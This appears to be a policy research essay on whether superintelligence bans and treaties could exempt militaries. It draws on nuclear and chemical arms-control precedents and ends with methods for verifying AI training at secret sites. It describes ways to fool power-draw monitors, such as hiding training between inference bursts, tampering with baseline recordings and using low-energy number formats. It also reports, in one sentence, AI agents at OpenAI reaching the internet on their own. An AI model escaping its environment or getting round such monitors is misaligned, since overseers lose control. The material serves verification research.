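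The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed dividing nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. It classed mining uranium and producing bomb material in quantity as dangerous, even if a government only wanted electricity. Only an international authority could do this work. Countries and companies could do safe work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors.

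This would have made violations much easier to prove. If only the authority may enrich uranium, inspectors can prove a violation by finding anyone else's enrichment plant, without having to know what it is for.

The difficulty was deciding what was safe. The group classed some large power reactors as safe if their fuel was "denatured", or mixed with other forms of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. This works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium. The US government exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 and disclosed the test in 1977. The group had at least expected the line between safe and unsafe uses to change, and wanted the authority to keep reviewing it.

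The United States presented a version of the plan at the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The plan is a good argument for drawing the line according to danger, but because it was never adopted, nobody knows whether it would have worked.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 again separated civilian from military uses by purpose. A country without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for peaceful use if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the work. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could accept such intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has so few uses. An inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or ships. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to secrets about nuclear technology.

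### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. One American test in 1962 left a crater almost 400 metres wide. By 1988 the Soviet Union had carried out more than 120 peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as sealing burning gas wells and creating underground storage.

Nuclear explosives designed for civil engineering, such as digging harbours, could also be used as weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-armed countries could carry out peaceful explosions for others, but countries without nuclear weapons could not build the devices for any purpose. India, which never joined the treaty, exploded its own device in May 1974 and called it peaceful.

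In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They exempted peaceful explosions and promised to negotiate a separate agreement about them. Without that second agreement, either government could have tested a bigger weapon and claimed the explosion was for a civilian project, such as digging a canal.

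In a second treaty, signed in 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union capped each peaceful nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons, the same limit the first treaty set for weapons tests. Any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and the 1976 treaty covered explosions elsewhere. Because the limits matched, neither side could test a bigger bomb by calling it peaceful.

The two governments also allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, which excavation might require, but only if the other side could measure each explosion separately. When a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers with their own instruments.

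Setting the same size limit for peaceful explosions and weapons tests was enough only while weapons tests were legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans weapons tests of any size, so even a small peaceful explosion would have taught the country conducting it something about weapons that other countries could no longer learn. China argued for an exemption for peaceful explosions until June 1996, then dropped the demand. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, though a future review conference could reconsider peaceful ones if every member agreed. It still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force.

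### Nerve agent for testing gas masks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies toxic chemicals by purpose because some of them also have civilian uses. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. The convention therefore lets manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, but prohibits putting it in artillery shells.

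Since inspectors can't see intentions, the Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts chemicals into lists. Schedule 1, the strictest list, contains chemicals with very few civilian uses, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Phosgene is on a looser list, and companies that make large amounts of it must declare their plants and accept inspections.

The convention includes a kind of military exemption. An army needs real nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, so each country may hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. It may make them at a single small facility where no reaction vessel exceeds 100 litres and the vessels larger than five litres have a combined capacity of no more than 500 litres. One other facility may make up to ten kilograms a year for protective work. The government must declare these facilities, report what they produce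 and let inspectors in.

One tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but it is too little for a long chemical war. Russia alone had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The limit on vessel size also makes it hard to increase production quickly without new equipment, which an inspector could notice.

In July 2023 the convention's inspectorate confirmed that member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Undeclared weapons have been the bigger problem. The inspectorate's investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Novichoks were not on any of the convention's lists until members added them the following year, but they were already illegal as weapons because the purpose test covers any toxic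 chemical, listed or not.

Chemical weapons fit Vaynman and Volpe's theory well. They had a narrow role in armies, so inspections revealed few military secrets. But industry uses chemicals widely, so chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

### Submarine fuel and India's reactors

Nuclear rules also contain two exemptions that leave military work outside inspection.

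The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons but not from powering warships with reactors. The standard inspection agreement therefore lets a government withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of accounting and inspection, for a military use other than weapons or explosives. The government has to tell the agency first and promise not to make weapons with the material. It must also agree with the agency on when safeguards will stop, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to secret information about the warship.

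This line is drawn by purpose, and it becomes hardest to check when a government might want to cross it. No country had used the clause by September 2021, when Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, but the three governments plan to supply the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, which would make it difficult to remove the uranium secretly. Brazil wants to build its own submarine and make its own fuel, so inspectors there will have more to worry about.

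India had built bombs and power stations within one national program. In 2005 the United States offered to resume civil nuclear trade if India separated its civilian and military facilities. In its plan of March 2006, India promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium.

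India decided which facilities were civilian. It listed as civilian only those that would no longer do work of "strategic significance", and left out even harmless ones if they stood inside a larger strategic complex. This made practical sense, since inspectors visiting a civilian laboratory inside a weapons centre might see more than India wanted them to.

India placed 14 reactors under safeguards, so foreign suppliers could sell fuel for them with some confidence that it would not end up in a bomb. But India accepted no limit on its military facilities and kept the right to decide whether future reactors would be civilian. Critics also pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Inspectors could not prevent this even if they accounted for every kilogram of imported uranium.

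### Which exemptions would work for AI?

The exemptions for chemical defence and, after 1976, for peaceful explosions were the easiest to defend. Both had limits that outsiders could check, set in litres for chemical defence and in kilotons for explosions. A government that wanted either exemption had to declare the work, and it also had to admit inspectors to the chemical facility and observers to the largest groups of explosions. The limits also kept the exempt work below the level each treaty was trying to prevent.

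The submarine clause requires a declaration but allows the material to go uninspected. India's plan clearly separates civilian reactors from military ones but does not limit the military program. That was reasonable for a trade agreement, but it would be a poor model for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a particular technology.

Each case has a rough equivalent in AI, though all the comparisons break down somewhere.

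| Case | Rough equivalent in AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| German civil aircraft | A limit on training that applies to everyone | An approved aircraft stayed slow, but a model can gain abilities after training |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report | An international body does all the dangerous training | Few countries had atomic plants in 1946, but AI chips are already in data centers around the world |
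| Peaceful nuclear explosions | The same limit for military and commercial training | Instruments abroad can detect a large explosion, but not measure a training run |
| Chemical defence facility | A small, declared military laboratory that studies dangerous models | A tonne of nerve agent stays a tonne, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them |
| Submarine fuel | Chips that an army removes from monitored data centers | An army could return every chip and keep the model it had trained |
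| India's reactors | Separate civilian and military data centers | A reactor can't move, but a company can send a model from one data center to another |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most attractive model for an AI treaty that allows some military use, but an AI exemption could safely cover only work well below the level needed to build superintelligence. Within that limit, an army could run finished models, or train small ones to study attacks and defences, at a declared facility with a fixed amount of computing power. The convention can allow a tonne of nerve agent because the danger grows with the amount, whereas even one superintelligent system might be too dangerous to allow.

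Separating military from civilian frontier training by purpose looks like a weak basis for a treaty, because armies and companies apparently share even the pre-training runs. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is most convincing for such an agreement.

A treaty can avoid part of the problem by restricting activities according to their danger rather than whether they are civilian or military. If a limit on computing power applied to everyone, inspectors would not need to know whether a large training run was military. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from lawful inference on the same chips, but that is a technical question and perhaps an easier one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence takes this approach.

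Integration would remain a problem, because inspectors would have to enter or monitor data centers that hold other people's secrets. But if inspectors could reliably recognise forbidden training, AI would move out of the dead zone and into the group of technologies that Vaynman and Volpe consider distinguishable but highly integrated. Governments have reached many agreements on such technologies, usually by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting what inspectors could see.

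A limit based on danger also catches harmless projects. A company that wanted a huge model only for medical research would be in the same position as the makers of the Staaken airliner. The limit would also have to be lowered as algorithms improved, and each reduction would affect more civilian developers. Somebody would need the authority to change it, as the Acheson-Lilienthal group recognised, and the evidence for each change would come largely from the companies and armies that the limit restricted.

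## Could a ban on superintelligence bind companies and spare militaries?

Two proposals for banning superintelligence differ on who would have to obey. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targets AI companies, and it is unclear whether it would also bind the Pentagon. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to give up superintelligence themselves and forbid it to everyone under their jurisdiction. Neither proposal explicitly exempts armed forces, but a legislature could add an exemption in several ways.

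### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released it on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it that day as "as-yet unnumbered", and it does not appear to have advanced since. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the current Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

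The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers building or deploying systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department.

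Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that also covered systems that only match human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection has some force against the bill's list of "precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An American nuclear weapons laboratory might want a model specifically to help design weapons.

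The sponsors' stated reasons are all about companies. In a press release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Neither that press release nor the summary mentions the armed forces. Roll Call reports that firms would need final approval before "public deployment", but a model that runs only on a classified network may never be publicly deployed.

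### Is an army a "person or entity"?

According to the sponsors' summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. If the bill uses the same words, a court would have to decide whether they cover the Pentagon.

US courts presume that the word "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The company Return Mail had a patent on a method of handling undeliverable post, and the Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel it. The law let "a person" other than the patent's owner make such a request. Six of the nine justices held that the Postal Service was not a "person" because it is part of the government. Congress can override the presumption, but judges look for some positive sign in the law that it meant to.

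"Entity" is a wider word, and in ordinary use it includes government agencies. Representative Latta's antitrust amendment refers to "non-Federal entities", which implies that some entities are federal. But the penalties in the Sanders-Casar summary suggest a narrower meaning, because entities would face the "corporate death penalty" and persons up to 20 years in prison. The Air Force can't be dissolved like a company, so a judge might conclude that "entity" means a private organisation.

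A ban might still apply to individual officers. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept phone calls without permission applied to federal agents who had tapped a smuggling ring's telephones. The court considered the presumption against binding the government weaker when a law affects the government's employees and not the government itself. A colonel who carried out a forbidden training run might therefore be committing a crime even if the Pentagon was not, though the administration that employed the colonel would decide whether to prosecute.

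Congress could settle this in the bill, since the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "person" to include most government agencies. Senator Slotkin's bill on military AI names the Department of Defense, but the defence secretary could personally waive its limits on autonomous lethal force, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison doesn't quite fit a universal ban, because American law forbids private citizens to build nuclear weapons but lets the government build them.

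British legislators face the same problem. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a UK bill also seeks a ban. British courts presume that a law does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless the law states or clearly implies that it does. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court applied that rule and held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply in state-run prisons. A ban on superintelligence that did not make clear that it binds the Crown could likewise fail to bind the Ministry of Defence.

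### What governments would promise under the draft treaty

Article I of the draft treaty covers armies because they are part of the governments it binds, whether or not they count as persons. Each member government promises that it "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and that it will prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so.

In Article II, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with superhuman abilities great enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so if anyone exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission, the other members may presume that the aim was superintelligence. An army therefore could not excuse a huge training run by saying the model was for logistics.

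Article IV of the treaty bars governments from conducting or permitting any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins may not exceed 10²³ FLOP, and anything above 10²² FLOP needs prior approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so the treaty would stop new training well below the present frontier.

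Militaries could keep the models they have and adapt them a little. The Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data might even fit under the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. So a model with 100 billion weights could learn from about 170 billion tokens, a very large archive, before reaching that limit.

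Article IV would also let the treaty's technical body authorise larger training runs, under its supervision, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Military work is not on the list. A government could ask for it, but the United States and China could each veto the request.

The Sanders-Casar ban is based on what a system can do, while the treaty limits the size of the training run. Scher and colleagues would also rather regulate abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under a ban based only on abilities, an officer could start a training run in good faith and learn only after it ended that it had violated the ban.

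### Five ways to write an exemption

Suppose a ban covers everyone and forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Legislators who wanted to spare the military could add any of these clauses.

| Exemption by | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The ban does not apply to the armed forces. |
| Purpose | The ban does not apply to training exclusively for military purposes. |
| Contract | The ban does not apply to work under a contract that the defence secretary has certified. |
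| Facility | The ban does not apply inside declared military sites. |
| Use only | The armed forces may run models that others may not, but they may not train above the limit. |

The use-only exemption matters when a ban restricts running models as well as building them, as the Sanders-Casar bill does.

### A lab with a classified contract

In the opening hypothetical, a private lab trains a very large model for the army, which pays the lab and supplies secret data.

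A ban that exempts only the armed forces seems to forbid a private lab from training superintelligence for them. But contractors would argue that they were acting for the government, and they could cite US patent law as a precedent. When a company uses a patented invention for the government with the government's consent, the patent's owner has to seek compensation from the government instead of suing the company. Legislators who wanted the ban to bind contractors would have to say so in the exemption. Even then, the army could hire or borrow the lab's engineers. OpenAI's contract already lets the company place staff inside military commands, and if those staff wrote the code and an officer started the run, it would be hard to decide who was training the model.

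Under a purpose exemption, the lab could go ahead if the model was exclusively military. That would be hard to prove or disprove for a general-purpose model. Most of what soldiers do with ChatGPT is office work, so a model built to help them would help an insurance company equally well.

A contract exemption plainly allows the training run, and the lab may not need a big contract to qualify. By March 2026, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Unless the law required the government to pay the full cost, a contract of that size could exempt a training run that cost the company a hundred times as much.

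If a ban exempted military facilities, whether it applied would depend on where the chips are. Location is easier to check than purpose, though the law would have to exclude commercial data centers on leased military land from the exemption. A commercial lab could still send its staff to do the prohibited work at a military site.

The use-only exemption is the only one that stops the lab however it arranges the work. Under it, nobody may train above the limit, regardless of who employs the staff or pays for the training.

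### A cluster bought for inference

Suppose an army buys 10,000 H100-equivalents to run chatbots for its staff. The purchase would not be surprising, since the Pentagon has well over a million users and too few chips. It would cost about $310 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Then an officer takes the chatbots offline and uses the chips to train a new model.

Scher and colleagues count an H100-equivalent as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10,000 of them perform 9.89 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, the army would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

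An H100 would reach this speed if it trained with 8-bit numbers at half its maximum speed. Scher and colleagues assume this elsewhere in the draft and call the assumptions "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, so the same speed is its maximum, which no real training run sustains. At half that maximum, the army would need 56 hours.

| Size of training run | What happens at that size | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
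|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The treaty requires approval above this | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | The treaty forbids further training of older models above this | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty forbids all training above this | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The Sanders-Casar pause starts here | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than this | 117 days |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the last comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Some of those Claude models advanced the frontier. So a cluster that an army could plausibly buy for its chatbots could, in under four months, do as much computing as a frontier model needs.

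As with the Livermore supercomputer, though, chips would not be enough without training data, good algorithms and experienced people. A cluster built for inference may also have slower connections between its chips, which would lengthen the training run. These obstacles would probably matter more to a military working alone than to one with help from a company's engineers.

The army could train past 10²⁴ FLOP without taking the chatbots offline. It would take four nights at eight hours a night, or 12 days using a tenth of the chips.

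This training run is legal under the actor exemption. It is also legal under the facility exemption if the cluster is inside a declared site, and under the purpose exemption if the new model is for military work. Under the contract exemption, if soldiers do all the work themselves, there may be no contract for the defence secretary to certify, so the army would be breaking the law by doing what a company could do legally under a certified contract. Legislators would presumably fix this by exempting the army's own work too, which would reintroduce an exemption by actor.

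The use-only exemption forbids the training run, but enforcing it requires someone to detect the run. A monthly inspection would probably happen after the army had finished training the model and copied it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A rival would then know that the cluster existed, but perhaps not what it was running on a given day.

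The clause also needs a careful definition of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, so a cluster training a model this way could look like one serving users. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training. A use-only exemption would have to do the same, counting both the attempts and the weight adjustments.

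### Military methods in commercial products

In the third case, a lab's engineers help an exempt program train a model ten times above the limit, and some of what they make or learn ends up in the lab's products.

A ban can restrict what happens to a model after training. The Sanders-Casar bill would forbid companies to build or deploy superintelligence, so a lab could not legally sell a superintelligent military model even if an exemption had covered its training. The contract could also require the lab to delete its copies of the weights. A facility exemption has an advantage here because the law could require the weights to stay on site.

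The model's answers are harder to control. A lab could use them to train a smaller commercial model by distillation and stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. The contract could forbid this, but an outsider would have trouble proving it had happened.

Methods are the biggest problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of computing operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's number. Sometimes a single idea cuts it much further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have reduced it 7.2-fold.

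Suppose researchers in the exempt program discover a method that cuts the operations needed for training by two-thirds. They take it back to the lab and use it in a legal commercial training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The model is as capable as one that would previously have taken 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far above the limit. Nobody has taken a file out of the military site or exceeded the training limit. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, so transferring a method this way could matter more than stealing a model.

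The exemptions by actor, purpose, contract and facility all leave this route open. A government could try to close it by classifying the methods, as it does with nuclear weapon designs, and by barring anyone who worked on the exempt program from commercial AI research. That would be severe in a field where a few companies employ most of the experts. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research itself, for governments as well as companies. A use-only exemption allows no oversized training run to learn from, but military researchers could still discover useful methods in small experiments.

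### The case for an exemption

The best-known objections to the Sanders-Casar bill are to the ban itself, so the case for a military exemption has to be inferred from them. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach". President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

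The best argument for a military exemption in a national law is the risk of acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. After that, the PLA could download better models than the Pentagon was allowed to buy. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. This argument would be much weaker for an exemption in a treaty that China also kept.

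A military exemption might also be necessary to get any ban at all. EU governments insisted on keeping military AI out of their own law, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. A ban on companies alone would still have some effect, since companies train every publicly known frontier model. A military that wanted to continue would need time to build a program almost from nothing.

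Supporters of an exemption could also point out that the military already has isolated networks. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own, and that the company had taken nearly two weeks to discover it. The office's press release presents this as a reason for a ban, but it is also a reason to keep dangerous systems on computers with no internet connection. Isolation would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere and harder for a thief to steal it. It would do less to limit the model's influence on its users. An army would build a superintelligence to act on its answers, so a system that could mislead its users could do harm without an internet connection.

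### The case against

Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, it remains when a military owns the system. Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrict have similar fears. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports a ban and thinks that the "most likely outcome" of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

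An army exempt from the ban would have a legal monopoly only at home, so it would still face the kind of competition that arguably makes companies reckless. The PLA would have every reason to assume that an exempt American program was trying to build superintelligence, and would want its own. Some in Washington are already interested in very advanced AI. Congress Docket, a legislative tracker, lists a Senate bill to create a committee on artificial general intelligence inside the Pentagon, with the deputy defence secretary as one of its chairs.

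An exemption would also concentrate power. Sanders and Casar's September summary defines superintelligence to include AI that could overthrow or undermine the US government. With a military exemption, only the armed forces would be allowed to have such a system in the country. Scher and colleagues fear that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Just as few people might control a classified program, and the public would know less about it. Elected leaders do oversee the military, unlike private companies, so the strength of this objection depends on how well that oversight works.

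A ban could bind both companies and national militaries but exempt a single international institution. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposed this with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member countries would run the institution jointly, and no one else in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. The proposal resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, and it would face the same difficulty of persuading rivals to trust one institution.

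Contractors would have strong reasons to use any exemption for militaries. Today a $200 million Pentagon agreement is a negligible sum for OpenAI. If commercial frontier training became illegal, a military contract would be a company's only lawful way to keep training frontier models, and it would be worth far more to the company than the payment. Companies that wanted to stay in the field would compete for these contracts, and researchers who wanted to work on the strongest models would move to the companies that won them. The ban might move frontier development into classified facilities without slowing it very much.

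### Can it be written, and would the ban still work?

A competent drafter could write most of these military exemptions, but whether the ban would still prevent superintelligence is much more doubtful.

| Exemption by | Can it be written clearly? | Could the ban still prevent superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Yes, if it states whether contractors count | No, because the army may train a model of any size |
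| Purpose | Not for general-purpose models | No, because a military purpose doesn't make the model safer |
| Contract | Yes | No, because any lab with a certified contract may continue |
| Facility | Yes | Only if the law also limits computing power at the site |
| Use only | Yes, with a careful definition of training | Possibly, if inspectors can detect training in time |

An exemption for military facilities that strictly limited their computing power would resemble the one for chemical defence laboratories, but it would not satisfy an army that wanted to compete at the frontier of AI.

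The use-only exemption is the most promising because it would let armies keep doing what they mostly do now, which is run models that companies have trained. But it depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if an AI could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well. An army that could run such a model freely could use it to design a better one, and the limit on training would protect less and less as algorithms improved.

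An exemption for armed forces is more reasonable if legislators mainly want to slow commercial competition or keep dangerous products off the market. The Sanders and Casar bill aims for more than that. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. If its text follows the summary, it may still exempt the Pentagon by accident. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "including any agency of the United States" after "person or entity". They would then have to persuade Congress to bind the US military while China's remained free.

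## How could an agreement cover military facilities without exposing their secrets?

Suppose an air force has 10,000 AI chips that run chatbots, analyse satellite pictures and simulate missile flights. A rival government wants to know that none of these chips is training a forbidden model, but the air force doesn't want to reveal which pictures it is studying or how well its missiles fly. An inspector therefore has to determine whether any of the chips is training a forbidden model while learning as little else as possible about their use.

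### What the draft treaty would require

Article V of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100 chips, including military ones. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chips and connections. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

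The register itself exposes a military secret, because rivals could use it to locate an army's computers and strike them. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since other governments could more easily disable concentrated chips if someone broke the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar disclosure under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, when they gave each other the coordinates of their declared weapons in a classified agreement.

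Article VII adds continuous checks on what the declared chips are doing. Under paragraph 5, these checks would vary with how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those admitted. A military AI cluster is both sensitive and very likely to do AI work, and the draft doesn't settle which factor should count for more.

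Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if governments see it as unfair. Companies might complain too. If a cloud provider has foreign inspectors in its machine rooms while a competitor does similar work on a military base under much lighter checks, the provider might try to move its own work there.

Paragraph 3 of the draft limits this privilege. If the available checks can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, with no exception for armies, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

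This could happen often, because the automated methods are mostly unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. It notes that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, but physical access is what the owner of a military site most wants to limit.

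### Slower links between chips

Inspectors may be able to recognise training without reading any data, because chips that train a model together have to keep sharing updates to its weights. This requires transferring far more data than sending out text does.

An agreement could limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to users but not the weight updates for a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

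A group of 128 H100 chips can still train a model by itself, though, and at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it would reach the treaty's training limit in about 91 days. A group of 16 would need two years but would be less useful for running the biggest models. Researchers are also getting better at training over slow connections. And a supercomputer that simulates nuclear explosions needs fast links for its legitimate work, so this method is better suited to computers that run a military's chatbots than to those in its weapons laboratories.

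### Power meters

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second stretches. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because the chip's power use briefly dips during them.

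They also tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful trick was to train a small add-on to the model in short bursts between ordinary requests. The software caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip. The four tricks slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that might suit secret sites better. The operator declares the kinds of work a chip does, and inspectors record the current the chip draws during each kind. An alarm then sounds whenever the current stops matching the recordings. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Inspectors wouldn't need to read any requests or know which model was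 running.

An alarm means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared computing unrelated to AI, so an army would have to declare and record every kind of job, including its secret simulations, or face constant suspicion. Even a list of job types and times could be revealing if, for instance, image analysis surged before an attack.

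Inspectors would also get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour if each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Kimpson had too little data to estimate that rate precisely, but it would have to be much lower at a military site, where every alarm gives a rival a reason to ask for a closer look.

The recordings are another weakness, because an operator can secretly train a model while inspectors are recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity. The monitor then missed a kind of hidden training that it had always caught before, and nothing showed that it had stopped working. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a suspected warhead with measurements of a known one, because they must first be sure that the known one is real. Inspectors at a data center would have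 to supervise the recordings closely, which is hard to do with the reduced access in paragraph 5.

Power meters are much worse at measuring how much computing a chip has done. The energy an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers and on their values, and multiplying zeros takes little energy. An operator can do the declared work with numbers that take less energy to process, then use the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used this method on an Nvidia A100 to hide computing equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. They calculated that, at worst, the total energy could allow hidden work equal to 116 percent of capacity (the figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format).

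Several favourable assumptions bring this worst case down to 5.9 percent. One is that inspectors can observe the chip's clock speed, which they have no practical way to do yet. If the same percentage held for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden share would equal 590 chips, enough to pass the treaty's training limit in about 20 days. So inspectors would have to rely mainly on the pattern of the current, which can show that training is going on even when the total energy looks normal.

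An army would probably prefer one meter on the building's power supply to a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data center, but only in simulated data. The experiments with real hardware used single chips, so nobody has yet shown that inspectors could police a military cluster by measuring its power use.

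### Network taps and reruns

Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on two reports from 2025. *Six Layers of Verification*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes taps on a cluster's network. An Oxford report on verification by Harack and colleagues proposes a "digital perimeter" that keeps a tamper-proof record of the cluster's traffic.

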